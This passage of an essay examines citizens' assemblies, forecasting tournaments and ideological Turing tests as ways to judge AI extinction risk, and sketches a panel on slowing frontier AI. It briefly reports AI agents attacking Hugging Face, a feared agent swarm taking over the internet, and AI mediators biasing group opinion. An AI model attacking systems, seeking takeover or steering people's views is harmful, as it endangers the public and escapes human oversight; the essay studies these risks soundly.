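In 2023, Tessler and colleagues also ran a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen by lot to match the British population. The assembly met for three one-hour sessions. Support for reaching net zero carbon emissions rose from 75% to 80%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Opinions on Brexit didn't change. The climate result is weak evidence, because it only just passed the usual statistical test and the assembly discussed nine questions. With nine independent tests, there is a 37% chance that at least one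 will pass by luck. The assembly heard no expert testimony, and the machine can't check facts, so a group could have converged on a mistake.

Later experiments have mostly tested related systems. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) had people reflect with an AI before talking to each other. The gap between a group's most extreme members then shrank by 0.56 points during discussion, compared with 0.37 and 0.45 in the other two conditions. Opinions moved in the same overall direction in all three conditions, which is some reassurance that the AI wasn't steering people.

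Other results are less encouraging. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found that when language models summarised 1,000 opinions, every model tested represented minority opinions less well than the rest. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) used a mathematical model and simulations to show that a small bias in an AI that relays people's opinions can grow as it spreads through a network.

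In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) let AI agents deliberate on behalf of absent users. Agents that relied on stored profiles gave more similar opinions than agents that had interviewed their users about the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". An organiser who counted those as 36 people's views would badly overestimate the independent support for them.

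Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a group statement, and none was best at both representing the participants and giving policymakers something to act on. The ranking is uncertain because they used AI judges and only ten deliberations, but the UN's scientific panel seems to have faced a similar trade-off.

### Who controls the question and the briefing?

Whoever sets the options can influence the result. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that participants in a deliberative poll can choose only from a limited list drawn up by someone else. In the Korean poll, for example, the organisers also asked about nuclear power in general, and 53% of the panel wanted the country to use less of it. Without that question, the panel's verdict on the two reactors would have suggested that it supported nuclear power.

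Organisers can let participants add their own questions. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes a Taiwanese deliberation on AI governance whose organisers first collected opinions online and then built the meeting around the five statements that divided people most. Opinions drew closer on one of the five and stayed sharply divided on another. Letting participants add questions takes some power away from the organisers, though people can only propose questions they already know to ask.

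Briefings are harder to make fair, because lay people have to learn the subject from somebody. Frazier (2026) proposes in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* that 100 randomly selected Americans choose the documents that set out how AI models should behave. They would first train for three months with materials compiled by experts in government and industry. Those experts could easily pass on their own assumptions about which dangers are realistic, even if every sentence in the materials were true.

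The Harvard event about AI and extinction shows how readily newcomers follow a single expert. Kestin and Soares report that 60% of the attendees who knew little about the subject raised their estimate of the risk after about an hour, and none lowered it. Their confidence also rose more than anyone else's. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. The moderator raised counterarguments, but Soares was the only speaker.

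A better arrangement is for opponents to write the briefing together and print both versions of any passage they can't agree on. Each side will then catch the other's omissions, but not an assumption they share, such as the idea that only governments can slow AI development.

### When agreement hides a mistake

Two people can support the same policy for incompatible reasons without noticing. Researchers try to detect this with the Deliberative Reason Index, which *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) explains. Participants rate a list of considerations and rank some policies. For each pair of participants, researchers calculate the correlation between their ratings and the correlation between their rankings, then take the gap between the two. The index is 1 minus twice the average gap.

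If two people's ratings of the considerations correlate at 0.8 and their rankings of the policies at 0.7, the gap is 0.1, which suggests that they prefer similar policies for similar reasons. If their ratings correlate at −0.2 and their rankings at 0.9, the gap is 1.1, and they may stop agreeing on policy once they have to work out the details. Two people who disagree about both considerations and policies can also have a small gap, so agreement alone doesn't improve a score on the index.

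Flechtner applied the index to 1,980 simulated deliberations among groups of five AI agents. The groups started with about a third of the diversity of human assemblies. Their discussions were about as respectful and well argued as human ones, but the index rose only slightly, mostly on the less ethically contested topics. A polite discussion is therefore poor evidence that anyone has learned from it.

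Critics of the Habermas Machine object to making agreement the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that Habermas didn't think deliberation should be structured towards consensus. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a range of opinions, and that people may endorse it as a fair record of a disagreement. That is a reasonable defence of the statements, but the system still selects the one it predicts people will like most. A statement with an inaccurate estimate of extinction risk could easily be selected if it made everyone comfortable. The Deliberative Reason Index wouldn't detect the error either, since a group can reason consistently from a false estimate.

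### When governments ignore the result

President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the climate proposals of 150 French citizens "without a filter", then rejected or weakened many of them. In 2021 the citizens gave his government's response an average of 3.3 out of 10. More recently, about 150 randomly selected Europeans spent three months on 23 recommendations about democracy and technology. According to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*, the European Commission said the recommendations would inform its work, which commits it to almost nothing.

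The Korean government got a usable decision because it had asked a narrow question and promised beforehand to respect the answer. A government could reasonably refuse to make that promise on a larger subject, since nobody elected the panel. It could still promise to respond publicly to each recommendation by a set date and give reasons for any it rejects.

AI poses a further problem because no single government controls it. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) argue for a global citizens' assembly on how fast companies should develop the most powerful systems. They compare the race to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. Nobody prefers the hare, and hunters leave only because they expect others to. On this view, companies and governments would slow down together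 if they trusted each other to do so, and an assembly independent of them all could help build that trust.

The argument depends on whether the players prefer a shared slowdown. If one government would rather win the race, a credible assembly won't change its incentives. Washington and Beijing also might not trust the same assembly, and people from countries that punish dissent might not be able to speak freely in it.

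### Extinction as a question for the public

No published assembly or deliberative poll seems to have asked a representative group what chance of human extinction it would accept, and for what benefit, and measured the group's views before and after deliberation. The exercises on climate, reactors and AI agents dealt with harms that most people would survive, and people may reason differently about a harm that would leave no survivors to compensate.

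It is also unknown whether a few days of discussion would make people's answers about very small probabilities more consistent. Someone might refuse a risk of 1 in 1,000 but accept a risk of 0.1%, though the two are equal. If many people still did that after a careful briefing, the limits they set on acceptable risk would be of little use to a government, though their reasons might still be useful.

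Future generations would lose the most from extinction and can't enter the lottery that selects members. An organiser could ask some members to argue on their behalf, but a person who thinks that people who never exist lose nothing would object to giving future generations a vote. A briefing on engineered pathogens would also have to leave out any evidence too dangerous to publish.

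## How can a framework be tested before any catastrophe occurs?

A government choosing between a forecasting tournament, an expert panel and a citizens' assembly wants to know which is most accurate about extinction, but it can't find out by waiting to see whether humanity survives.

### What ten quiet years would show

The worried group in the 2023 study put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Suppose the danger is the same every year, which statisticians call a constant hazard. The chance of getting through all 77 years is then 80% on the worried forecast and 99.88% on the sceptical one. The chances of getting through the first ten years are

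0.8^(10/77) = 97.14% and 0.9988^(10/77) = 99.98%.

Ten years without a catastrophe therefore favour the lower forecast by a ratio of 0.9998/0.9714, or about 1.03. Someone who initially thought the two forecasts equally likely to be right should then put the probability that the lower one is right at 50.7%. Even if humanity reached 2100 safely, the ratio would be only 0.9988/0.8, or about 1.25. A catastrophe would favour the higher forecast by about 167 to 1, but it might leave no survivors to learn from it.

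Many worried people expect the danger to rise as AI becomes more capable, which makes a quiet decade even less informative. If the hazard grows in proportion to the time since 2023, less than 2% of it falls in the first ten years, and the ratio drops to about 1.004. If the danger starts only after 2033, the quiet decade is practically no evidence. A quiet decade would be stronger evidence if the worried group expected the danger early. For example, the ratio would be about 1.11 if all the danger were spread evenly between 2023 and 2045.

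The historical record is also biased, because people can look back only on histories in which they survived. They would find no human extinction in the past, however likely it had been. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2024) discuss this bias, known as the "anthropic shadow", in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*.

Counting near misses can partly correct the underestimates that come from counting only catastrophes. If asteroids of a certain size have a 0.4% chance of hitting the Earth each year, there is a 67% chance that a given century has no hits, and someone who counts only hits in such a century will underestimate the danger. Asteroids that pass close by without hitting are more common, so they give a better estimate. This works because astronomers can calculate what share of close passes would end in a collision, but nobody knows what share of laboratory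 leaks or escaped AI systems would end in catastrophe.

### Substitutes for the outcome

The most obvious test is whether a framework makes people more accurate on near-term questions. One that makes them worse at predicting next year is unlikely to help them predict 2100. Improvement is harder to interpret, because the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no link between people's short-run accuracy and their long-run fears. Beard and colleagues also point out that superforecasters are much less accurate on events more than a year away.

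Researchers can check immediately whether a person's probabilities are consistent with each other. Someone who gives extinction a 3% chance by 2050 and a 2% chance by 2100 has made a mistake, whatever happens. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) lists many rules for catching such mistakes, including that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to one. Someone who sees a 40% chance of a powerful AI system by 2050, and a 10% chance of catastrophe if it arrives, must give a 4% chance to both happening. *Adaptively profiling models with task elicitation* (2025) relies on conditional checks like this because earlier work found that their results correlate well with language models' forecasting accuracy.

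It is less clear that they do so for people. *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (2024) asked respondents how likely someone was to act, then what chance of success that person expected and what chance they would need to act. About 70% of the first answers were consistent with the later ones. About 30% of respondents revised their judgements, but this fixed only 12.8% of the inconsistent ones. Coherence also does not settle the main dispute, since a person can be coherent whether they put the risk at 20% or 0.12%.

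Organisers should check each forecaster's answers for coherence, not the group medians, because the medians can conflict even when every forecaster is coherent. Suppose three forecasters put the chance of superintelligence at 10%, 50% and 90%, and the chance of extinction if it arrives at 90%, 10% and 50%, respectively. If they report overall risks of 9%, 5% and 45%, each is coherent, and the median overall risk is 9%. But the median answer to each of the first two questions is 50%, which together imply an overall risk of 25%.

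VOI and VOD measure the quality of the cruxes a group finds, which shows whether the debate has produced questions worth answering. Both measures depend on people's guesses about how they will change their minds, so participants can raise the score by predicting large changes. Groups that start further apart also have more disagreement to remove, so reporting VOD as a share of the original gap is fairer. When a crux resolves, the organiser should check whether people changed their minds as they had predicted.

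Retention means what participants still know some months later. A short test of the arguments on both sides would reveal who had seemed to follow the discussion but then forgot it, though not who had thoroughly learned a false claim. Stable forecasts are a poor measure of retained knowledge. Beard and colleagues describe a study of sea level rise in which Bamber and Aspinall asked experts the same question two years apart, without letting them consult their first answers. An expert whose answer changed may have been guessing both times, or may have learned something in between.

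Speaking time is easy to record, and a large imbalance suggests that one or two people have taken over. But a participant can make the decisive point in thirty seconds, or talk for her full share and be ignored. Giving equal time to a claim with almost no evidence can create false balance. It also helps to check whether anyone answered each person's main argument.

Participants' sense of fair treatment matters because people who feel cheated are unlikely to accept the result or come back. But participants may rate a useless debate highly because they liked the moderator, and the people with the strongest complaints may have left. Only 29 of the 87 scholars whom Isch and colleagues approached about adversarial collaborations took part in the survey. An organiser should also survey the dropouts and look separately at the scores from people whose side lost ground.

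### Did the argument change their minds?

A change of mind is a good sign only if it comes from an argument rather than social pressure. At the Harvard event on AI and extinction, the median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%. That exaggerates the shift because the answers were grouped in wide bands, and the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of 89 people, 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that attendees may have felt pressure to report a higher risk after hearing a talk that argued the risk was high. Anonymous polling reduces that pressure, but without a control group nobody can tell how much of the shift the pressure explains.

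Asking people why they changed their minds helps a little. Beard and colleagues describe an unpublished exercise in which David Manheim asked infectious disease experts about a natural disease that kills a billion people. When they disputed that this could happen, Manheim asked for a fundamental reason why it was impossible, and then what such a disease would have to be like. By the end, only one expert still called it impossible, now on the grounds that public health measures would always stop it in time. Argument seems to have changed the others' minds, though Manheim was pushing in one direction. The experts also refused to be quoted because they thought even discussing such events could hurt their reputations, so their public statements would have been a bad guide to what they believed.

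Who delivers an argument may also matter. In the debates reported in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, people who thought their opponent was an AI had 37% higher odds of moving towards the opponent's view. They may find it easier to give way to a machine, or they may have decided afterwards that an opponent who persuaded them must have been one. An experiment can separate these explanations by randomizing what people are told about their opponent. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* found that an AI could still debunk conspiracy theories when people took it for a human. This suggests that the arguments persuaded people, rather than the belief that they came from an AI, at least on a subject where the facts are mostly on one side.

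### The ideological Turing test

In the ideological Turing test, which the economist Bryan Caplan suggested in 2011, a person has to state an opponent's view so well that judges can't tell the statement from a real believer's. It is modeled on Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to test a machine by whether it could convince a judge that it was human.

Psychologists had tried something similar long before. A post on Econlib describes a 1972 study in which Dawes, Singer and Lemons asked students for and against the Vietnam War to write statements that each side would endorse. Both hawks and doves rejected more of the statements meant to express their own view when the other side had written them.

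Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, ran a much larger version in Britain. They recruited 600 people on opposite sides of debates about veganism, Covid-19 vaccines and Brexit, and asked each for three reasons for their own position and three that an opponent might give. Another 1,200 people then rated their agreement with the reasons without knowing who had written them. An imitation passed if a rater from the imitated side agreed with it at least as much as that side agreed, on average, with its own members' reasons.

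About 54% of the imitations passed on vaccines, 65% on Brexit and 71% on veganism. These rates are hard to interpret because some genuine reasons must also fall below the average for genuine reasons. The average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, are clearer. Vegans rated their own side's reasons 6.00 and non-vegans' imitations 5.81. Supporters of the vaccines rated their own side's reasons 5.96 and the imitations 5.21, a much larger difference.

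The researchers also made the test easier by removing insults and putting everything in the first person. One writer had called vaccine refusers "idiots" who expected to become magnetic, but the raters saw only a sincere statement of that fear. The raters also never had to guess which reasons were fake. Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* describes a study closer to Caplan's idea. In that study, 746 American readers earned up to $4 for telling real political statements from faked ones, and writers from both parties could pass.

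People who passed Brand and colleagues' test thought slightly better of their opponents. On Brexit, 41% of those who passed rejected the idea that the other side was ignorant, compared with 38% of those who failed. Time spent reading about a topic, or discussing it with opponents, did not predict success. This suggests that a framework may need to do more than put opponents in a room together to teach them each other's case.

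The test is still the best available measure of whether opponents have understood each other. The lists of arguments in the 2023 study were a weaker version because the organisers judged them. Imitating an argument about instrumental convergence would be harder than giving three reasons for eating meat, so it would be more useful for showing differences between frameworks. Participants would have to write under supervision, because a language model could now do the imitation for them. Passing would not show who is right, because people can accurately explain beliefs that are false.

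### Why agreement is a poor score

Suppose five people estimate the yearly chance that a certain kind of laboratory has a leak. Good records, which they haven't seen, put it at 2%. Their first estimates are 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 6%, so the median is exactly right. Then the most senior member presents a report counting only leaks that made someone outside the laboratory ill. Nobody notices the narrower definition, and all five agree on 0.2%, which is too low by a factor of ten.

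In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters both thought AI was very unlikely to reach gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, but it did. If discussion had brought them all to the same low probability, they would have agreed, but their forecast would have been about as inaccurate as before.

A good debate can also widen a disagreement, for example when two people with different starting beliefs learn the same new fact. An organiser should record whether participants' views converge, because that affects what the group can do together, but shouldn't count convergence as success unless some other measure improves too.

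### Four criteria for estimating existential risk

Beard, Rowe and Fox tried to rate methods without waiting for outcomes. They reviewed 67 published estimates covering 13 kinds of hazard and judged ten methods on four criteria.

- Rigour is how well a method uses the limited evidence. It should draw on many kinds of expertise, turn them into a judgement in a suitable way and make it easy to add new information.
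- Uncertainty is how well a method handles what people don't know. It should let them state their confidence, avoid hiding or compounding sources of doubt, and help them overcome bias.
- Accessibility depends on the time, skill and other resources that a small research group would need.
- Utility is whether the results are credible, give useful numbers and teach people something about managing the risk.

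The table shows their ratings for the methods closest to the frameworks in this debate, and for one modelling technique, Bayesian networks. These are diagrams that link possible causes of a disaster by conditional probabilities. Enhanced solicitation includes Delphi and IDEA.

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's opinion | Low/Medium | Very low | High | Low |
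| Survey of experts | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Survey weighted by skill or reputation | Low/Medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Enhanced solicitation | High/Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Bayesian networks | High/Medium | High | Low | Medium |

None of the ten methods came out best, and each scored low or very low on at least one criterion. Beard and colleagues wanted researchers to make more use of Delphi and similar methods. In *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* (2020), the risk analyst Seth Baum replied that decision-makers often care less about the numbers than about the analysis behind them. In *Existential Risk Assessment* (2020), Beard, Rowe and Fox accepted his point that there is a trade-off between rigour and accessibility, but thought the field could easily improve on both.

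The criteria make a good checklist for someone designing a framework, but the ratings are a few people's informal opinions, and nobody has checked them against results. The criteria are also about producing an estimate, so a method could score well on all four and still treat dissenters badly. Someone who cares about a fair hearing needs the other measures as well.

### A randomised comparison

The cleanest way to compare two frameworks is to assign people to them at random. *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2025) offers a small precedent. It reports an experiment in which 203 people debated or wrote in defence of either their own side or the opposite one. A similar experiment on existential threats could compare anonymous questionnaires with face-to-face work between opponents, using AI as the subject.

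The organisers would recruit 552 well-informed people, half of whom put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 10% or more and half at 1% or less. The two sides would jointly write a single briefing for everyone, and each participant would make private forecasts before and after six hours of work.

- In the questionnaire arm, 204 people in 34 groups of six, three from each side, would exchange forecasts and reasons without names over several rounds.
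- In the collaboration arm, another 204 people in 34 such groups would meet in pairs. Each would spend two hours with each of the three opponents, restating the other's view and looking for cruxes.
- In the control arm, 144 people would work alone, studying the briefing and writing out the case for each side.

The control group matters because people may improve just by thinking for six hours. If neither framework beats solitary reading, there is little reason to hold the debate.

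Before recruiting anyone, the organisers would publish the two main outcomes they plan to measure. One is the score on an ideological Turing test, in which ten outside judges from the imitated side say how likely each statement is to be genuine. The other is accuracy on 40 questions, half resolving within a year and half with answers already in obscure records. Both are necessary because the collaboration arm practises restating opponents' views, which would give it an unfair advantage if the imitation test were the only score. The questions should also cover several subjects and favour different expectations. If they were all about fast progress in AI, a framework that merely made people expect faster progress would look accurate in a fast year.

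The other measures would be secondary, including a test of retention after three months and a survey of everyone who dropped out. To estimate social pressure, the organisers could wait until the final forecasts were in, then show a random half of the participants in the two debating arms their group's median, without any reasons, and let everyone revise once more. Extra movement among those who saw the median would come from the number rather than from an argument, though some of it could be sensible, since other people's opinions are evidence.

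The sample size depends on the smallest difference worth finding. A difference of 0.4 standard deviations would put the average member of the better arm ahead of about 66% of the other arm. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, with a 2.5% false alarm rate for each of the two outcomes, each arm needs

2 × (2.24 + 0.84)² / 0.4² ≈ 119 people.

That would be enough if everyone worked alone, but members of a group influence each other, so their scores aren't independent. If a tenth of the variation in scores lies between groups, and five people finish in each group, the debating arms need 1 + 4 × 0.1 = 1.4 times as many people, or about 167 each. Starting each debating arm with 34 groups of six would leave 170 people if one dropped out of each group. At the same dropout rate, a control arm of 144 would end with about 120.

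| Work | Hours |
|---|---|
| Participants: 552 people for 15 hours each, including briefing, forecasts and follow-up | 8,280 |
| Facilitators: 68 groups for 7 hours each | 476 |
| Judges: 920 statements, ten judges each, 3 minutes per judgement | 460 |
| Organisers: questions, briefing, recruitment and analysis | 1,500 |
| Total | 10,716 |

The participants alone would work roughly seven times as many hours as the 22 people in the 2023 study probably did, assuming those 22 worked about 55 hours each, the average of the two groups' medians. Testing only for differences of 0.6 standard deviations would cut the number of participants by more than half but would miss smaller improvements. The assumption about variation between groups is a guess, so a pilot with a dozen groups should come first.

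Recruitment would be the hardest part. The 2022 tournament attracted only 80 experts across all its subjects, so most participants would have to be graduate students, forecasters and other informed generalists. Specialists with a reputation to protect might behave differently, so the organisers would need to repeat the comparison with a smaller group of them before recommending either framework to a government.

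## How could such a process be built, and what if disagreement remains?

A debate is most useful while people can still act on the result. In late 2026 they could, because companies and governments were arguing about whether to slow the development of frontier AI (the most capable systems).

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called for a slowdown. He had seen little sense in the idea in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. By 2026, AI was speeding up AI research, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He now thinks an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

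Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines a law under which a company that trained a much more capable model would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later ones. Anthropic would try a 14-day version of this wait and delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei still rejects a pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

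Others want much more. Eli Lifland, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. Häggström, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the driver has to stop, not just slow down.

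Ramez Naam doubts the premise, estimating in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that AI's contribution to its own improvement would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger for that improvement to sustain itself. In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity supports laws that keep people in control of AI research, but thinks that imposing broader limits would mean ignoring the costs to economic growth and national security.

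### Splitting the question

An organiser should first ask each person what they mean by "slow". Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Lifland's model predicts that postponing the training run would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since other research would continue. Both could be right, because Amodei is measuring a company's lead over its rivals, while Lifland is measuring the time until dangerous capabilities arrive.

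The organiser could define three options: no new limits, a 90-day wait before companies use new models in AI research, and a two-year pause in building more capable systems. She should add that existing products would stay available under all three. Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that many people who hear "slow down AI" imagine someone switching off ChatGPT.

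Next she separates facts from values. How much time a 90-day wait would gain is a factual question. In Lifland's model, it would gain about two months before AI can fully automate AI research, with wide uncertainty. Whether researchers would use that time well and whether China would slow down too are also factual questions. How long a delay in new medicines people should accept for a given reduction in risk is a question of values. Amodei's father, for example, died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A panel of citizens chosen by lot could consider that question while the specialists concentrate on the facts. Without this step, people may argue for weeks about the size of a risk when they actually disagree about how much to give up to reduce it.

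### Recruitment and first estimates

Sixteen specialists would be enough for a first attempt. Four would favour a pause, four a slowdown, four only narrow rules on self-improvement, and four no slowdown at all. *The Case Against Pacing the AI Frontier* (Kumar, 2026) defends the last position. The organiser would choose people within each group for their expertise and distinct arguments. Equal numbers keep one camp from dominating the discussion, but the report should state how common each view is among experts, to avoid false balance.

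At least two members should come from China, because a panel of Americans could easily misjudge what China would accept. Critics there have called the American proposals a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

Every participant should get the same hourly rate, the same number of hours and a briefing on every position. In the 2023 study of AI risk, the typical sceptic worked far longer than the typical concerned participant, and only the sceptics had to study the other side's case beforehand. Equal terms would make it harder to attribute the result to one side's better preparation. At 60 hours each and $150 an hour, paying the participants would cost $144,000, which a government could easily afford.

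Before meeting, participants should each privately estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 under each of the three options. Independent answers show how much people disagreed before they influenced each other. Asking about every option also prevents a mistake that is easy to make when the organiser asks only how large the risk is. The numbers in the table are invented.

| | No new limits | 90-day wait | Two-year pause |
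|---|---|---|---|
| Vera | 30% | 29% | 20% |
| Tom | 4% | 2% | 1.5% |
| Ines | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

Vera fears AI far more than Tom does, but she expects the 90-day wait to reduce the risk by one percentage point, while he expects it to reduce the risk by two. If she thinks safety will take many years of work, as Lifland does, she would expect a short wait to achieve little. Ines thinks a pause would slightly increase the risk by letting a less careful country take the lead. An organiser who saw only the first column would probably misjudge who supports the wait.

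### From restatement to review

Each group then states the others' arguments until the people who hold them accept the wording. This keeps people from spending the debate refuting views that nobody holds. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* criticised two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to change society gradually. They replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that the criticism mostly didn't address their actual views. Their critics saw self-improvement as a crux, but Narayanan and Kapoor had barely discussed it because they think the main obstacles lie outside AI systems and can't be removed by better design.

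Narayanan and Kapoor have had better results from eight to ten moderated conversations. People can ask for clarification at once, and they feel freer to ask stupid questions because the participants edit the conversation before publishing it. The organiser should therefore have participants make their restatements in private calls, but outsiders then can't see how anyone arrived at the final wording.

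The groups can then look for cruxes they could settle within months. METR, which tests advanced AI systems, found that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, according to Hyperdimensional. Critics thought fast-growing spending on computing power might explain the speed-up. The panel could ask how much faster than before Anthropic would improve its models if its computing power stayed constant. A large speed-up should worry the sceptics, and a small one should reassure people who expect AI to accelerate its own development. Following Kahneman's rules, each side should write down in advance what it would conclude from each answer.

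Amodei and Lifland also disagree about how much time safety research needs. Before any slowdown starts, both could name results that researchers should achieve within six months if a year or two is enough. Missing those targets would support Lifland, but he might still be right if researchers met them, because the early problems may be the easiest.

The panel's report should give the estimates for each option, the unresolved cruxes and signed minority statements, so that a vague consensus can't hide the disagreement. It should also set a review every six months, because people can easily keep relying on a verdict after its evidence is out of date. In September 2026, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the whole internet, so September 2027 would be a natural date for one review. The panel would need to agree now on what test would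 show that ability, so that it doesn't have to wait for an actual takeover attempt.

### When a company shapes the agenda

Companies can influence a debate by paying for it, choosing its questions or controlling the data. METR depended on Anthropic for access, and critics of its study blamed some of the gaps on Anthropic's heavy redactions. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that outsiders cannot check Anthropic's six-week delay, because they never saw the original schedule and the company alone decides when it is ready to resume.

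Several commentators, including Albergotti (2026) in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, think AI companies would profit from a slowdown. In PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won't Slow Adoption*, the executive Maya Mikhailov says most business customers don't use the newest models, so selling existing ones brings in more money. She adds that a slowdown could invite rules that hurt cheaper rivals. But according to Tech Trenches, Anthropic warned investors before selling its shares to the public that safety measures could cost it revenue and slow its progress relative to competitors. A company could gain if everyone slowed down and lose if it slowed down alone, so its motives are a poor guide to whether a slowdown is wise.

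A better safeguard is to keep anyone with a stake in the answer from controlling the process. Governments and donors with different views could pay into a common fund before the debate starts, with no right to withdraw money or see drafts early. Each side would add the same number of questions. Companies would testify and provide data under a contract signed in advance, but their employees wouldn't sit on the panel. This would exclude some of the people who know most about frontier systems, and companies might refuse to sign the contract unless a law required it.

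### Evidence too dangerous to publish

An information hazard is a danger that comes from spreading true information. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, Anthropic disclosed in November 2026 that unreleased models had helped develop an algorithm related to lattice-based cryptography, which is the basis of two major security standards. If an AI system found a serious weakness in such a standard, the details would be strong evidence of how capable AI had become, but they would also help thieves and spies.

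The panel could appoint four reviewers with security clearance, two chosen by supporters of a slowdown and two by opponents. They would examine the dangerous evidence and publish how much it had changed their estimates, but not its details. The reviewers, not the company, would decide what to omit from the public report and would label each omitted item as dangerous or commercially sensitive, so that the company couldn't withhold embarrassing data by calling it a security risk.

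Keeping the group small makes leaks less likely. If each person who sees a secret has an independent 2% chance of revealing it, the chance of a leak is 28% with all sixteen participants and 8% with four. But a smaller group also weakens criticism, because the four may all miss the same problem and outsiders can't catch their mistakes. Someone who distrusts the reviewers has little reason to accept their numbers, even though her side chose half the group.

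### Debate as a way to delay

Companies can keep training models while a panel talks, so delay benefits anyone who opposes a slowdown. If METR's estimate is right, Anthropic would now make about as much progress during six months of debate as it used to make in a year. Delay can also benefit people who want restrictions, if a pause is already in place. The American government's 2014 pause on funding certain virus experiments lasted three years while officials and scientists discussed what should replace it.

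The organiser should set a deadline, and the government should adopt an interim rule that expires on a fixed date, so that neither side gets its preferred policy by stalling. For example, the panel could have six months to report. Meanwhile, companies would have to wait 30 days before using new models in AI research, and this rule would lapse three months after the report unless lawmakers renewed it.

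The interim rule might still be a mistake, and the panel might miss important evidence that arrives a month after the deadline. People who prefer the interim rule to the likely verdict would also have some reason to obstruct the panel. A panel also can't impose such a rule itself, and Amodei says some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government support.

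### Agreeing on a policy for different reasons

The sixteen members might finish as far apart as the participants in the 2023 study did. Cass Sunstein's *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) describes how people can act together anyway. Judges often agree on a ruling without agreeing on the theory behind it. Likewise, people can pass a law to protect an endangered species even if some value nature for its own sake, some hope to find medicines in it and others believe that God created it.

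Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied this idea to AI in *Bridging the Gap* (2021). They argued that researchers who worry mainly about AI's present harms and those who worry about its long-term dangers could cooperate on selected policies while keeping their distinct views. For example, both might want independent testers to have access to AI systems, some to look for biased decisions and others for signs of dangerous abilities. If one group's concern turned out to be mistaken, the policy would still have the other group's support.

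The 2026 dispute included some agreement of this kind. Amodei, Lifland and the OpenAI employee all oppose letting AI systems build their own successors without human control. Narayanan thinks such closed-loop self-improvement is a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power, and he wants enough points at which people can oversee the process. He doubts, however, that an intelligence explosion (a rapid surge in ability as AI improves itself) is close.

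Some people favour a general slowdown for reasons that have little to do with catastrophe. The National's *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* (2026) argues that companies need time to learn to use the AI they already have. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, addresses people who want rapid progress and sums up the case as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". These allies might withdraw their support early, since a business that has caught up has no further reason to want a slowdown.

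Such agreements are also fragile when applied to new cases. Suppose an AI system designs its successor and a person approves the design after ten minutes. Someone who wants only formal human control might accept this, while someone who fears an intelligence explosion would not. The people who wrote the rule would then have to return to the reasons they had set aside. They could reduce this problem by working through a few borderline cases before signing.

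### What two opposed camps agreed on

In November 2025, five people known for opposite views of AI published a list of what they agreed on, in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen had worked on AI 2027, a scenario in which AI quickly becomes superhuman. Narayanan and Kapoor had written the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI to electricity and the internet. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini wrote the first draft from conversations with the five, who revised it until they thought it represented their views.

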